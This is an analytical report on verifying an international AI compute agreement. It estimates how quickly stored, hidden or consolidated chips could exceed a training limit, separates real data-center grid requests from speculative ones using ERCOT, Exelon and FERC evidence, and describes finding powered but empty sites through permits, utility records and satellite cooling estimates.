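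Assuming a rack of 72 chips costs $4 million, $3 billion a month buys roughly 54,000 chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that chips of this generation are worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. One month's deliveries therefore come to roughly 135,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a site of about 135 MW. These deliveries go to one company, and only some of the chips wait in storage. But if a few large sites were delayed by a few months, the chips stored in the meantime could perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of being switched on.

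Hidden chips would have the same effect, and nobody knows how many there are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary use at smaller firms. Any that a government had secretly set aside would still need somewhere to run, such as an empty hall with power.

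New production is slower and easier to stop. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make that memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that a coalition could track every new AI chip from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed. A party that broke the agreement would then get new chips only from factories on its own territory or in countries willing to help it. Those chips would also take time to put into use. Cottier and Bye assume four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use, nearly as long as it takes to fit out a powered shell when the equipment is at hand.

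China also makes AI chips, but on a much smaller scale. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

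Imports could change China's position much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so the shipment would need around 3 GW of sites, and prepared sites would suddenly matter a great deal. The forecast may exaggerate how long China would need to match the shipment, because the Council sees a far wider gap between Huawei and Nvidia than Somala and Bye find. It writes that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

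Both governments currently discourage such a shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes US rules under which Chinese customers may use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company that obeys both has almost nowhere to put the chips. Nvidia calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market. But either government could reverse its policy in a day, and an analyst who had counted only domestic production would then badly underestimate China's chip supply.

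### Why a party would move chips it already runs

The largest supply of chips is already in use in data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. It estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days if they could all work on it at once.

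A government that took over such chips would have little reason to move them. It could stop the customers' work, load its own software and data, and start training where the chips already are. Moving them would mean disconnecting racks and cooling pipes, then transporting, reinstalling and testing everything, and the chips would do no useful work in the meantime. When a party can train on the chips in place, an empty shell adds nothing to its breakout capacity.

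Consolidation makes sense when the chips are scattered and the forbidden run is very large. For example, a party with a million H100-equivalents spread evenly over ten sites might need 90 days to bring them together in one fitted-out hall. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 289 days at any one of the old sites. In the new hall it would take 29 days, or 119 including the move, which saves 170 days. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, moving the chips would only cause delay, since one of the old sites could finish in three days. The two options take equally long at about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

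That break-even point assumes that the ten sites cannot work together. Developers can link data centers by long-distance fibre and train one model across several of them, though this slows training. The better this works, the larger a run has to be before moving chips is worth the delay. A quicker move lowers the break-even point, to just over 10²⁶ FLOP if it takes 30 days instead of 90.

A party might also move chips to protect them from attack. Scher and colleagues would let states use force to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed, and a declared facility full of chips is an obvious target. Several unlisted halls would be harder to find and destroy. But inspectors at the declared facility would see the racks leave, so they would learn of the violation weeks before training began. This tactic would work better with chips that inspectors had never counted.

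### Leaving the chips or removing them

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets existing chips keep running in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues raise the objection that a country that decided to break the agreement might use these chips to build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others far more time to intervene.

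The run times above partly support the first half of that argument. A 1 GW site would pass the treaty's limit in 42 minutes, so even inspectors who noticed the change of workload immediately could not convene a meeting before the run ended. But passing the limit is much easier than building a superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, which was already public when the draft appeared, passed it with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much more computing or new research a superintelligence would need, so the response time that Scher and colleagues care about is longer than 42 minutes by an unknown amount.

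The decade is a rough judgement, and most of it must be time spent rebuilding chip factories and their suppliers, since even a data center on bare land usually takes only 24 to 54 months to build. If a party gave up its chips but kept all its powered shells, the shells would save it time only if it could rebuild the factories faster than it could build new data centers. The estimate also depends on finding nearly every chip first. A party with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents and an empty 100 MW hall could be training within three months, regardless of the state of the factories.

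Scher and colleagues nonetheless leave the chips in place because people use them for existing AI services, and a treaty that ended those services would be harder to agree on. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would stop a rogue state even if the infrastructure remains. They also concede that they may not have struck the best balance between political viability and effectiveness. Enforcement is the weak point because retraining on chips already in place would give other states so little time that they would need to agree on a response beforehand.

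Prepared sites hardly affect either version of the agreement, because the chips are already in data centers under one and there are no chips to house under the other. Prepared sites would matter most under an intermediate arrangement in which the parties took their chips out of service and stored them intact. A party breaking out would then have to reinstall its chips, and one with fitted-out halls could be many months ahead of one without.

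### Scarce power in the United States, scarce chips in China

The unused chips in Amazon's warehouses suggest that power was scarcer than chips for at least one large American company in October 2026. 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都"缺电"，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a fuller account of the same emails on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the intended data centers had room for more racks but not enough electricity to switch them on. By the test, those data centers could hold no more chips, despite the spare floor space. Meanwhile, the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips had risen about 40 percent from its January low, to $6.01.

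Chip rental prices help show whether chips or powered sites are in short supply. If chips sit unsold or in storage while rental prices rise, powered sites are probably scarce, because customers are competing for the chips already running. This had changed by the end of November, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Unsold servers and falling rental prices suggest that demand has weakened or that the supply of powered sites has caught up, so power may no longer set the pace for the whole country. Either way, the unsold servers add to the chips available for a breakout.

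China has more electricity than its chips can use. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's vast expansion of electricity supply as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. But more electricity adds no training capacity for a party that lacks the chips to fill its existing sites. The main benefit of the extra power is that China can run less efficient chips.

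Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much efficiency matters. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of the cooling equipment that four buildings there can support 286 MW of IT power. Three are running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The campus is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or an eighth at the top of the range.

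Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power of the running chips at 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's campus at Abilene needs about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that the next building at Horinger will need 135 MW for another 37,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or 3.6 kW each. The computing capacity an empty shell could hold usually grows as chips improve, but it may not grow for a Chinese shell that has to wait for domestic chips.

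At Horinger's present ratio, a site with 1 GW of IT power would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 61 days instead of 29. Filling the site would take about 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than two-thirds of the 907,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Most of those are presumably in use elsewhere. A second shell of this size would stand mostly empty unless China imported chips or emptied other data centers.

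Horinger is weaker evidence that chips are scarce than these figures may suggest. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from the cooling capacity, Huawei's sales and a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent across the Horinger New Area. If that rate holds for Huawei's four buildings, about 70 MW of their capacity has no servers, but commercial data centers often keep some racks free. The construction dates are ambiguous too. Two of the buildings were nearly finished in February 2025. One was running by June. The other still lacked several cooling towers and started only in May 2026. Huawei may have had trouble getting the towers, or it may have been in no hurry because it had no chips for the building.

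The stronger evidence comes from the supply of chips. Besides the production gap with Nvidia, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. A company with spare chips would have little reason to delay those sales.

A compute agreement that froze chip production would probably push the United States toward the same position as China. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an interview covered by 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026) that Amazon has to invest in buildings two years ahead but in servers and network equipment only a few months ahead. It can therefore stop buying servers if it doesn't need them. On the day of a freeze, two years of buildings would already be under way. 龙 cites Cleanview's estimate that Amazon has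 44 GW of data-center capacity in development, against 13.9 GW in operation. The first of those sites to come online would take the chips waiting in warehouses, and later ones would stand empty. After that, another shell would shorten American breakout time only if chip factories restarted, or if the United States needed somewhere to gather or hide the chips it already had.

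## Separating real sites from speculative grid requests

Much of the data-center capacity that companies have announced exists only as requests to connect to the grid. Many of these requests are ghost demand, for projects that nobody is likely to build. Counting every request would therefore greatly overestimate a party's latent capacity, but some requests are for sites only months from receiving power, so an analyst can't ignore them all.

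### From request to energised substation

A developer starts by applying to the utility that owns the local power lines, naming a site, an amount of power and a start date. Texas is a good place to follow what happens next because the grid operator for most of the state, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes how much load has reached each stage.

The utility first decides whether to study the application. AEP Texas requires a study fee, proof that the developer controls the site, evidence of financial capability and disclosure of overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. For the study, the developer supplies a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's electrical equipment would react to a disturbance on the grid. Large data centers can disconnect almost instantly when the voltage dips, and ERCOT calculated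 in June 2026 that one disturbance could cause more than 3.2 GW of load to disconnect.

After the study, a developer who accepts the utility's terms signs an interconnection agreement, which creates the grid reservation. The developer also pays part of the cost of the new lines and transformers and posts financial security, such as a letter of credit that the utility can draw on if the project fails. The developer then gives the utility notice to proceed, and crews build the lines and the substation. Before the site can draw power, ERCOT checks that the grid will stay stable with the new load and approves the connection.

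ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, a system it had built for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. In 2025 alone it received 225 new requests (ABC13, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). By the time ERCOT finished one developer's study, other projects had joined the queue and the results were out of date. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a joint study called Batch Zero for loads of 75 MW or more. ERCOT will take the most advanced projects as given ("base load") and divide the remaining grid capacity among the others, giving each a yearly allocation from 2028 to 2032.

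ERCOT's report for April 2026, which Data Center Frontier summarises, divided 445.8 GW of requests as follows:

| Stage | Load | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met, not yet approved to draw power | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

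The small operating share does not prove that the remaining requests are speculative, because most requests are less than three years old and even a permitted site in the United States usually takes 18 to 30 months to start operating. The table is better evidence that little work has been done on most requests, since ERCOT had not received a study for almost three-quarters of the load.

*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a later presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state legislators, sorted 688 projects by whether they could enter Batch Zero. About 274 GW had no qualifying study, and another 20 GW was ineligible because the developers submitted no dynamic model. Roughly 205 GW was eligible, of which 65 GW qualified provisionally as base load. The stronger requests made up about 7 percent of the total in April, measured by what had met the planning requirements, and about 13 percent in July,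 measured by the provisional base load.

### Why one project becomes several requests

A developer with one customer often applies at several sites because it cannot know which utility will offer power first. Energy Central's *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*, a summary of a Financial Times story, describes developers who offer the same project to several utilities. Each utility adds the full load to its own forecast. If a developer requests 100 MW at each of five sites, the combined forecasts rise by 500 MW, although the customer will use only 100 MW.

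An extra grid request costs a developer far less than a delay. Ohio charges up to $100,000 for a grid study, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site about $550 million. At the maximum fee, an extra request is worth making if it gives the developer a 1 in 5,500 chance of starting a year earlier.

Other applicants have no customer. Argus Media reports complaints from developers and utilities about land speculators who seek "free options on power". A place in the grid queue raises the value of a field, so an owner can apply, wait for a buyer and withdraw if none appears. These applicants are the easiest to remove with a fee or a deposit, because their only gain is the higher land price.

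### How large the ghost demand is

Requests from large power users in Texas rose from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW, according to Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, and data centers account for about 90 percent of the requests. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, and allowing for cooling, sites of that size would hold more than 350 million H100-equivalents, while the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips.

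Reuters also found requests for more than 700 GW across parts of the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South, over ten times industry estimates of what US data centers now use. That total combines the Texas requests with about 270 GW reported by ten large utilities elsewhere. Reuters points out that some utilities report only projects with signed contracts while others include early inquiries, so the total is a poor measure of demand. A project proposed to utilities in both Texas and Ohio may also appear twice.

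State-level evidence suggests that most of the projects are at an early stage. Pennsylvania has more than 100 proposed data centers, but only 20 have applied for the permits they need, an official in the governor's office told Reuters. Most had secured neither a power source nor a customer. In Texas, the power company Vistra expects demand to grow by about 5 percent a year through at least 2030, according to Argus Media. That would add about 22 percent in four years, while the grid requests would add more than 500 percent.

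The real part of the demand is still large. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reports that PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the eastern United States, lowered its demand forecast. PJM's executives had warned that forecasts based on utilities' requests were irrationally high, but the lower forecast still has demand rising 17 percent by 2030, mostly because of data centers. A PJM spokesman told Reuters that "the load is showing up" faster than new power plants.

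### What happens when utilities ask for collateral

Exelon, which owns utilities in Illinois and the Mid-Atlantic, offers the best-documented test of stricter collateral. Its "high probability" data-center load fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026, Utility Dive reported. Over the same period, its utilities were signing transmission security agreements, which commit a customer to provide credit and make up any shortfall below a guaranteed amount of revenue. Exelon's chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, said the company was now weeding out speculative projects.

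That drop concerns only one category in Exelon's queue. According to BTW Media, the category covers projects in advanced design or with a transmission security agreement that federal regulators have approved. Another 25 GW is in current or future studies. Exelon's whole pipeline most likely shrank by 7 GW, or 16 percent, with all of the decline coming from the projects it had considered most probable. TIKR's *What Exelon Corporation’s Q2 Earnings Call Revealed About the Next PJM Auction* gives the new total as 36 GW, which is the sum of 11 and 25, and the old total of 43 GW is likewise the sum of 18 and 25. Utility Dive instead compares the 43 GW, disclosed in May, with the 25 GW alone, which would be an equally steep fall.

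If so, the result is more troubling for an analyst than the headline, because the projects that disappeared had already passed Exelon's earlier checks. Of the 11 GW that remains, only about 4 GW has signed agreements, backed by a total of $1 billion in collateral.

A signed grid agreement does not prove that a data center will be built. In July 2026 Commonwealth Edison, Exelon's Illinois utility, told the federal regulator that it had cancelled an approved agreement with PowerHouse Hillwood Holding. The public filing does not show the project's details, but the companies behind that name had been planning a $20 billion, 1.8 GW data center in Joliet, Illinois.

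Ohio's experience supports the same conclusion as Exelon's, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Reuters reports that the utility AEP Ohio's pipeline fell by more than half after the state adopted new rules in 2025, including the study fees. The Energy Central summary, from November 2025, put the reduction at about 30 percent. More projects may have left between the two reports, or the reductions may be measured from different totals.

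Many of the new requirements are large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for very large customers. Under an ordinary tariff, a customer pays mainly for the electricity it uses, so overstating its needs costs little. The new tariffs make it pay for most of the load it requested, even if it uses less. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes such measures emerging across the country but notes that how utilities profit complicates the effort. US utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason than their customers to reject doubtful projects.

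The next table compares three payments with the $550 million value of starting a 100 MW site a year earlier. *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) gives the Texas security as $50,000 per MW for most large loads. The Exelon figure is an average, calculated by dividing $1 billion by 4 GW.

| Payment | Amount for 100 MW | Chance of starting a year earlier that would justify losing it |
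|---|---|---|
| Ohio study fee, at most | $0.1 million | 1 in 5,500 |
| Texas security | $5 million | 1 in 110 |
| Exelon collateral, on average | $25 million | 1 in 22 |

These sums would stop a landowner who hopes to resell a field. They are less likely to stop a large company from holding places in two or three queues, especially if it can recover most of the money when it withdraws. They would hardly affect a government preparing to leave a compute agreement. At the rack price assumed earlier, the chips for a 100 MW site would cost about $2.2 billion, and even Exelon's collateral would add only about 1 percent to that cost.

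### The Texas audit as a trial of compulsory disclosure

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to verify every data center in the connection process before letting it proceed. ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The order is the closest existing trial of a rule requiring developers to prove how far they have developed their sites.

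Weber (2026) reports in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT planned to verify 250 to 300 large users and survey more than 400 large and medium ones. The verification tests whether a project of 75 MW or more qualifies for Batch Zero. The survey, which starts at 25 MW, concerns effects on the surrounding community. Governor Abbott wanted details of water use, cooling technology, public subsidies, on-site generation and ownership. Developers now have to reveal their ultimate owner, whereas earlier rules let them name just an affiliate company.

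Slides that ERCOT (2026) presented to the commission list what the verification covers. Depending on how a project qualifies, the developer must show that it:

- controls the land, through a deed, lease, purchase agreement or option;
- has ordered the equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive;
- has told the utility to start building the connection;
- has a confirmed end user for the power;
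- holds the necessary site approvals, or needs none;
- has binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor;
- has provided the required security and paid its share of the connection costs.

Developers must also disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which should expose some duplicates. For most items, the developer first attests in a legal declaration that it meets the requirement. ERCOT can then ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules, contracts or bank statements, and can inspect sites due to receive power before April 2027. None of these checks covers AI chips, so a site could pass them all and still have no servers on order.

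ERCOT disqualifies any large project from Batch Zero if it fails verification or does not respond, but must first offer a chance to explain any inconsistency. Losing a place in Batch Zero is a serious penalty for a developer who needs grid power. Projects that do not respond to the community survey face a lighter penalty, which is being named in a confidential version of ERCOT's report.

The pause held back 17 projects that needed only permission to draw power. Their combined demand would peak at 6,608 MW over five years, but they were ready to draw much less than that in August. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That estimate dates from the first week of the pause and covers far more than those 17 projects. The commission later let ERCOT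 continue its studies during the audit, which should reduce the delay for projects at earlier stages.

ERCOT was due to file both reports on 10 December 2026. On 7 December, The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) expected the release later that week, so there is no count yet of how many projects failed or did not respond.

In the earlier screening, ERCOT had reviewed 290 dynamic models by 20 August and initially found only about 18 percent acceptable. An unacceptable model is weak evidence that a project is speculative, because a developer with a real project can also get a new technical requirement wrong. ERCOT allows 24 days to correct the model. The 47 projects that submitted no model are more likely to be speculative. Nine developers asked for exceptions related to the deadline for financial security. They may have been short of money or just late,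 and a strict deadline would not distinguish between the two.

An agreement could copy the list of evidence more easily than the penalty. ERCOT can demand documents because it controls something the developer wants. A government that already has a powered shell needs nothing from a treaty body, and its own grid operator could confirm a false declaration. The size limits would also need to change, because the pause did not apply below 75 MW, and a 74 MW site could power about 57,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling. Those could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours, using the 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier.

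### Federal orders, Britain's queue and China's grid

The main Texas grid lies largely outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states. On 18 June 2026, FERC issued show-cause orders on the same problem to six regional grid operators, including PJM and the operators in California and New York (Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). The orders require each operator to defend its existing rules or propose new ones. They began a reform process but did not create a single national rule.

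FERC proposed that operators complete connection studies in 60 to 90 days and require deposits or project milestones, according to RMI, a US energy research group. FERC also wants operators to collect enough information to identify multiple requests for the same customer. This could catch duplicates that no single utility can see, if the operators compare their records. A developer with one request in PJM and another in Texas might still go undetected.

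In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with peak demand of at least 50 MW. The US Department of Energy's original proposal set the threshold at 20 MW and would have charged these customers the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause, as Collie and colleagues describe. A compute agreement that borrowed the 50 MW definition would have to specify whether three 40 MW buildings on neighbouring plots count as one site, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by dividing a campus.

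Under a reform that Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, approved in April 2025, the national system operator gives a confirmed connection date only to projects that can show they are ready, for example by holding rights to the land. Other projects lose their firm place in the queue, so an early but idle applicant cannot block a later one that is ready to build. However, land rights can include an option on the land, which a speculator can also afford. The reform also dealt mainly with power stations and batteries, so it is only indirect evidence of how such a test would work for data centers.

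Much less is public about how China allocates grid power. State-owned companies run almost all of the network, and the government steers large data centers toward designated computing hubs, including one at Horinger. The plans for these hubs are public, but most details of the power promised to particular sites are not, so Cottier and Bye had to rely on satellite images for Horinger.

Deposits would also be harder to interpret in China. When a state-owned developer pays a state-owned grid company, the money stays within the state, so the payment is weak evidence of commercial confidence. An analyst who relied on public grid records would get a detailed but inflated picture of American sites and almost no information about Chinese ones. An agreement between the two countries would have to require comparable contracts and equipment records from both.

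### A checklist for grid requests

The analyst should remove duplicate requests before applying any other test. This means grouping requests by ultimate owner and end user, then looking for equipment orders that could serve only one of the sites. In the earlier example of five requests for one 100 MW customer, the developer might hold options on all five plots but have ordered only one substation transformer. The requests should then count as one 100 MW project with an uncertain location. The other four plots are still a land bank, and each would take 24 to 54 months to develop from the beginning.

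The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to pass to the most expensive.

| Test | Evidence to request | How a speculative request could pass | How a real site could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land control | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | Options are cheap, and one company can hold many | A government provides the land, or an undisclosed affiliate holds it |
| Money at risk | Letter of credit or payment for grid works, with the refund terms | A rich developer pays to keep several choices open, or can get the money back | A state waives the deposit, or the site generates its own power |
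| Signed contract | Interconnection agreement with megawatts and dates, and a contract with the end user | Either side may cancel, or the power may be years away | The site uses its own turbines, or the contract is in another company's name |
| Equipment ordered | Purchase orders, proof of payment and delivery schedules | The buyer can resell the equipment or send it elsewhere | The owner rents equipment or takes it from a central stock |
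| Substation built | Inspection, transformer rating and approval to draw power | The substation may serve a factory or another data center | The site runs on gas, or its substation is the last part to be finished |

A cautious analyst could treat a request as speculative if it passes only the land test, and as uncertain if the developer has also put money at risk. To treat it as real, it is enough to have either a finished substation or both a signed connection agreement and equipment for that site. These cut-offs are a judgement, and the contract test needs particular care. AEP Texas alone reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier, which is more than the 31 GW across all of ERCOT's territory that had met the planning requirements by April 2026.

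Sites that generate their own power need a separate version of the last three tests, with a gas supply agreement in place of the interconnection agreement and turbines in place of the transformer and substation. Without this change, the first Colossus cluster in Memphis would have looked speculative shortly before it started running.

The checklist also has to assess a site's physical condition separately from the project's commercial prospects. If a developer builds a substation and a shell, then loses its customer and goes bankrupt, a utility would be right to remove the project from its demand forecast. But the building can still draw power, and a government could take it over and install chips within the 5 to 15 months that a powered shell needs. The site should therefore stay on the agreement's list until someone dismantles the connection or puts the building to another use, which inspectors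 or satellite images could help confirm.

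## Finding prepared sites and inspecting them

A search for prepared sites can begin with permits and company records, which are easy to read and sometimes appear before construction starts. Utility records and satellite images then help confirm what is at the site. A visit comes last because inspectors need permission to enter.

| Readiness stage | Permits and company records | Utility records | Satellite images | Visit |
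|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land held | Deeds and some announcements; options often stay private | Perhaps a connection request | An ordinary field | Little beyond the absence of building work |
| Permitted | Planned buildings, number and size of generators | A request or a study | Nothing until crews clear the land | The same, plus any early groundwork |
| Power contracted | Construction and equipment contracts | Megawatts and start date | Foundations or a substation, if work has begun | Transformer rating, equipment in storage |
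| Powered shell | A completion certificate | A large connection with almost no load | A finished roof and a substation, perhaps no cooling plant | Empty halls, available power |
| Fitted out without chips | Installation and testing records | Brief test loads, then almost no load | Cooling plant with still fans | Empty racks, power and cooling capacity |

Much of this table is based on reasoning, because the main public searches cover data centers that are running or under construction. Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after work has begun there, so most land banks are missing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. That percentage counts only chips in use, and no comparable public figure exists for empty halls.

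### Permits, company statements and utility records

In the United States, the most useful document is often the air-quality permit. Data centers need one because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists how many there are and the capacity of each. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though Epoch AI warns that it increasingly falls below it at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

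Analysts can also use documents to narrow a satellite search, which would take far longer if it had to cover a whole country. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not put permits online. A permit also records only a plan, which the developer may delay. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

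Company statements are even less reliable, because they can come late and overstate progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares statements by the developer Khazna with images of its 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced the project in October 2024, but construction yards were already visible there in May. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

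Utilities know how much power a site is allowed to draw and how much it uses. Investigators looking for a working data center search these records for a high, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers also have high, steady loads, including smelters, paper mills and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

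An empty shell should instead have a large grid connection and hardly any load. A building that could draw 130 MW but uses a few hundred kilowatts for lights and ventilation deserves a closer look. This test rests on reasoning alone, and nobody has published a trial of it. It would also flag closed factories, which is partly an advantage, since xAI built its first Memphis cluster in one. The main difficulty is that a foreign analyst can seldom see a utility's records without the host government's help. For sites that rely on gas turbines, inspectors would need to compare pipeline capacity with gas use.

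### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Satellite images show construction well. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, enough to show land clearing and large buildings. Commercial images with 30-centimetre pixels cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each and can show individual fans on a cooling unit. Large sites are hard to overlook once work begins. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's campus at Abilene needs a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and a few thousand construction workers.

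Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. It then estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much computing it can support.

The analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures the fans. A statistical model, based on specifications for hundreds of products, gives the cooling capacity of each unit. Two formulas follow:

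IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their modelled cooling capacity totals 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW converted from the water flow listed in a permit for the building. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, the building could support about 191 MW of IT power and would draw about 230 MW in total.

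Few estimates are likely to be that close. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. The model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where the true cooling capacity was known, and were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value in the others. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so these results are a weak test of its accuracy at a new site. Epoch AI's broader finding that 80 percent of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth is a better guide. If a site is estimated at 100 MW, there is a four in five chance that its real capacity is between about 71 and 140 MW.

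Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Abilene campus, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. A treaty body could do the same, but if a remote estimate were close to a legal limit, the body would still have a stronger case for inspecting the site than for alleging a violation.

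### Clymer's classifier and the 10 MW limit

Estimating the power of a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers because many of the buildings look generic. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centers in satellite images, gives some reason for optimism. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed all four smaller facilities (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

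Four facilities are too few to establish a detection limit. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point where the classifier starts to fail could be anywhere in that range. Even below 3.2 MW, a classifier that found half of all sites would have about a 6 percent chance of missing all four.

A national search needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If a country had a million large buildings and a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Permits and utility records could reduce that number, which is another reason to search them first.

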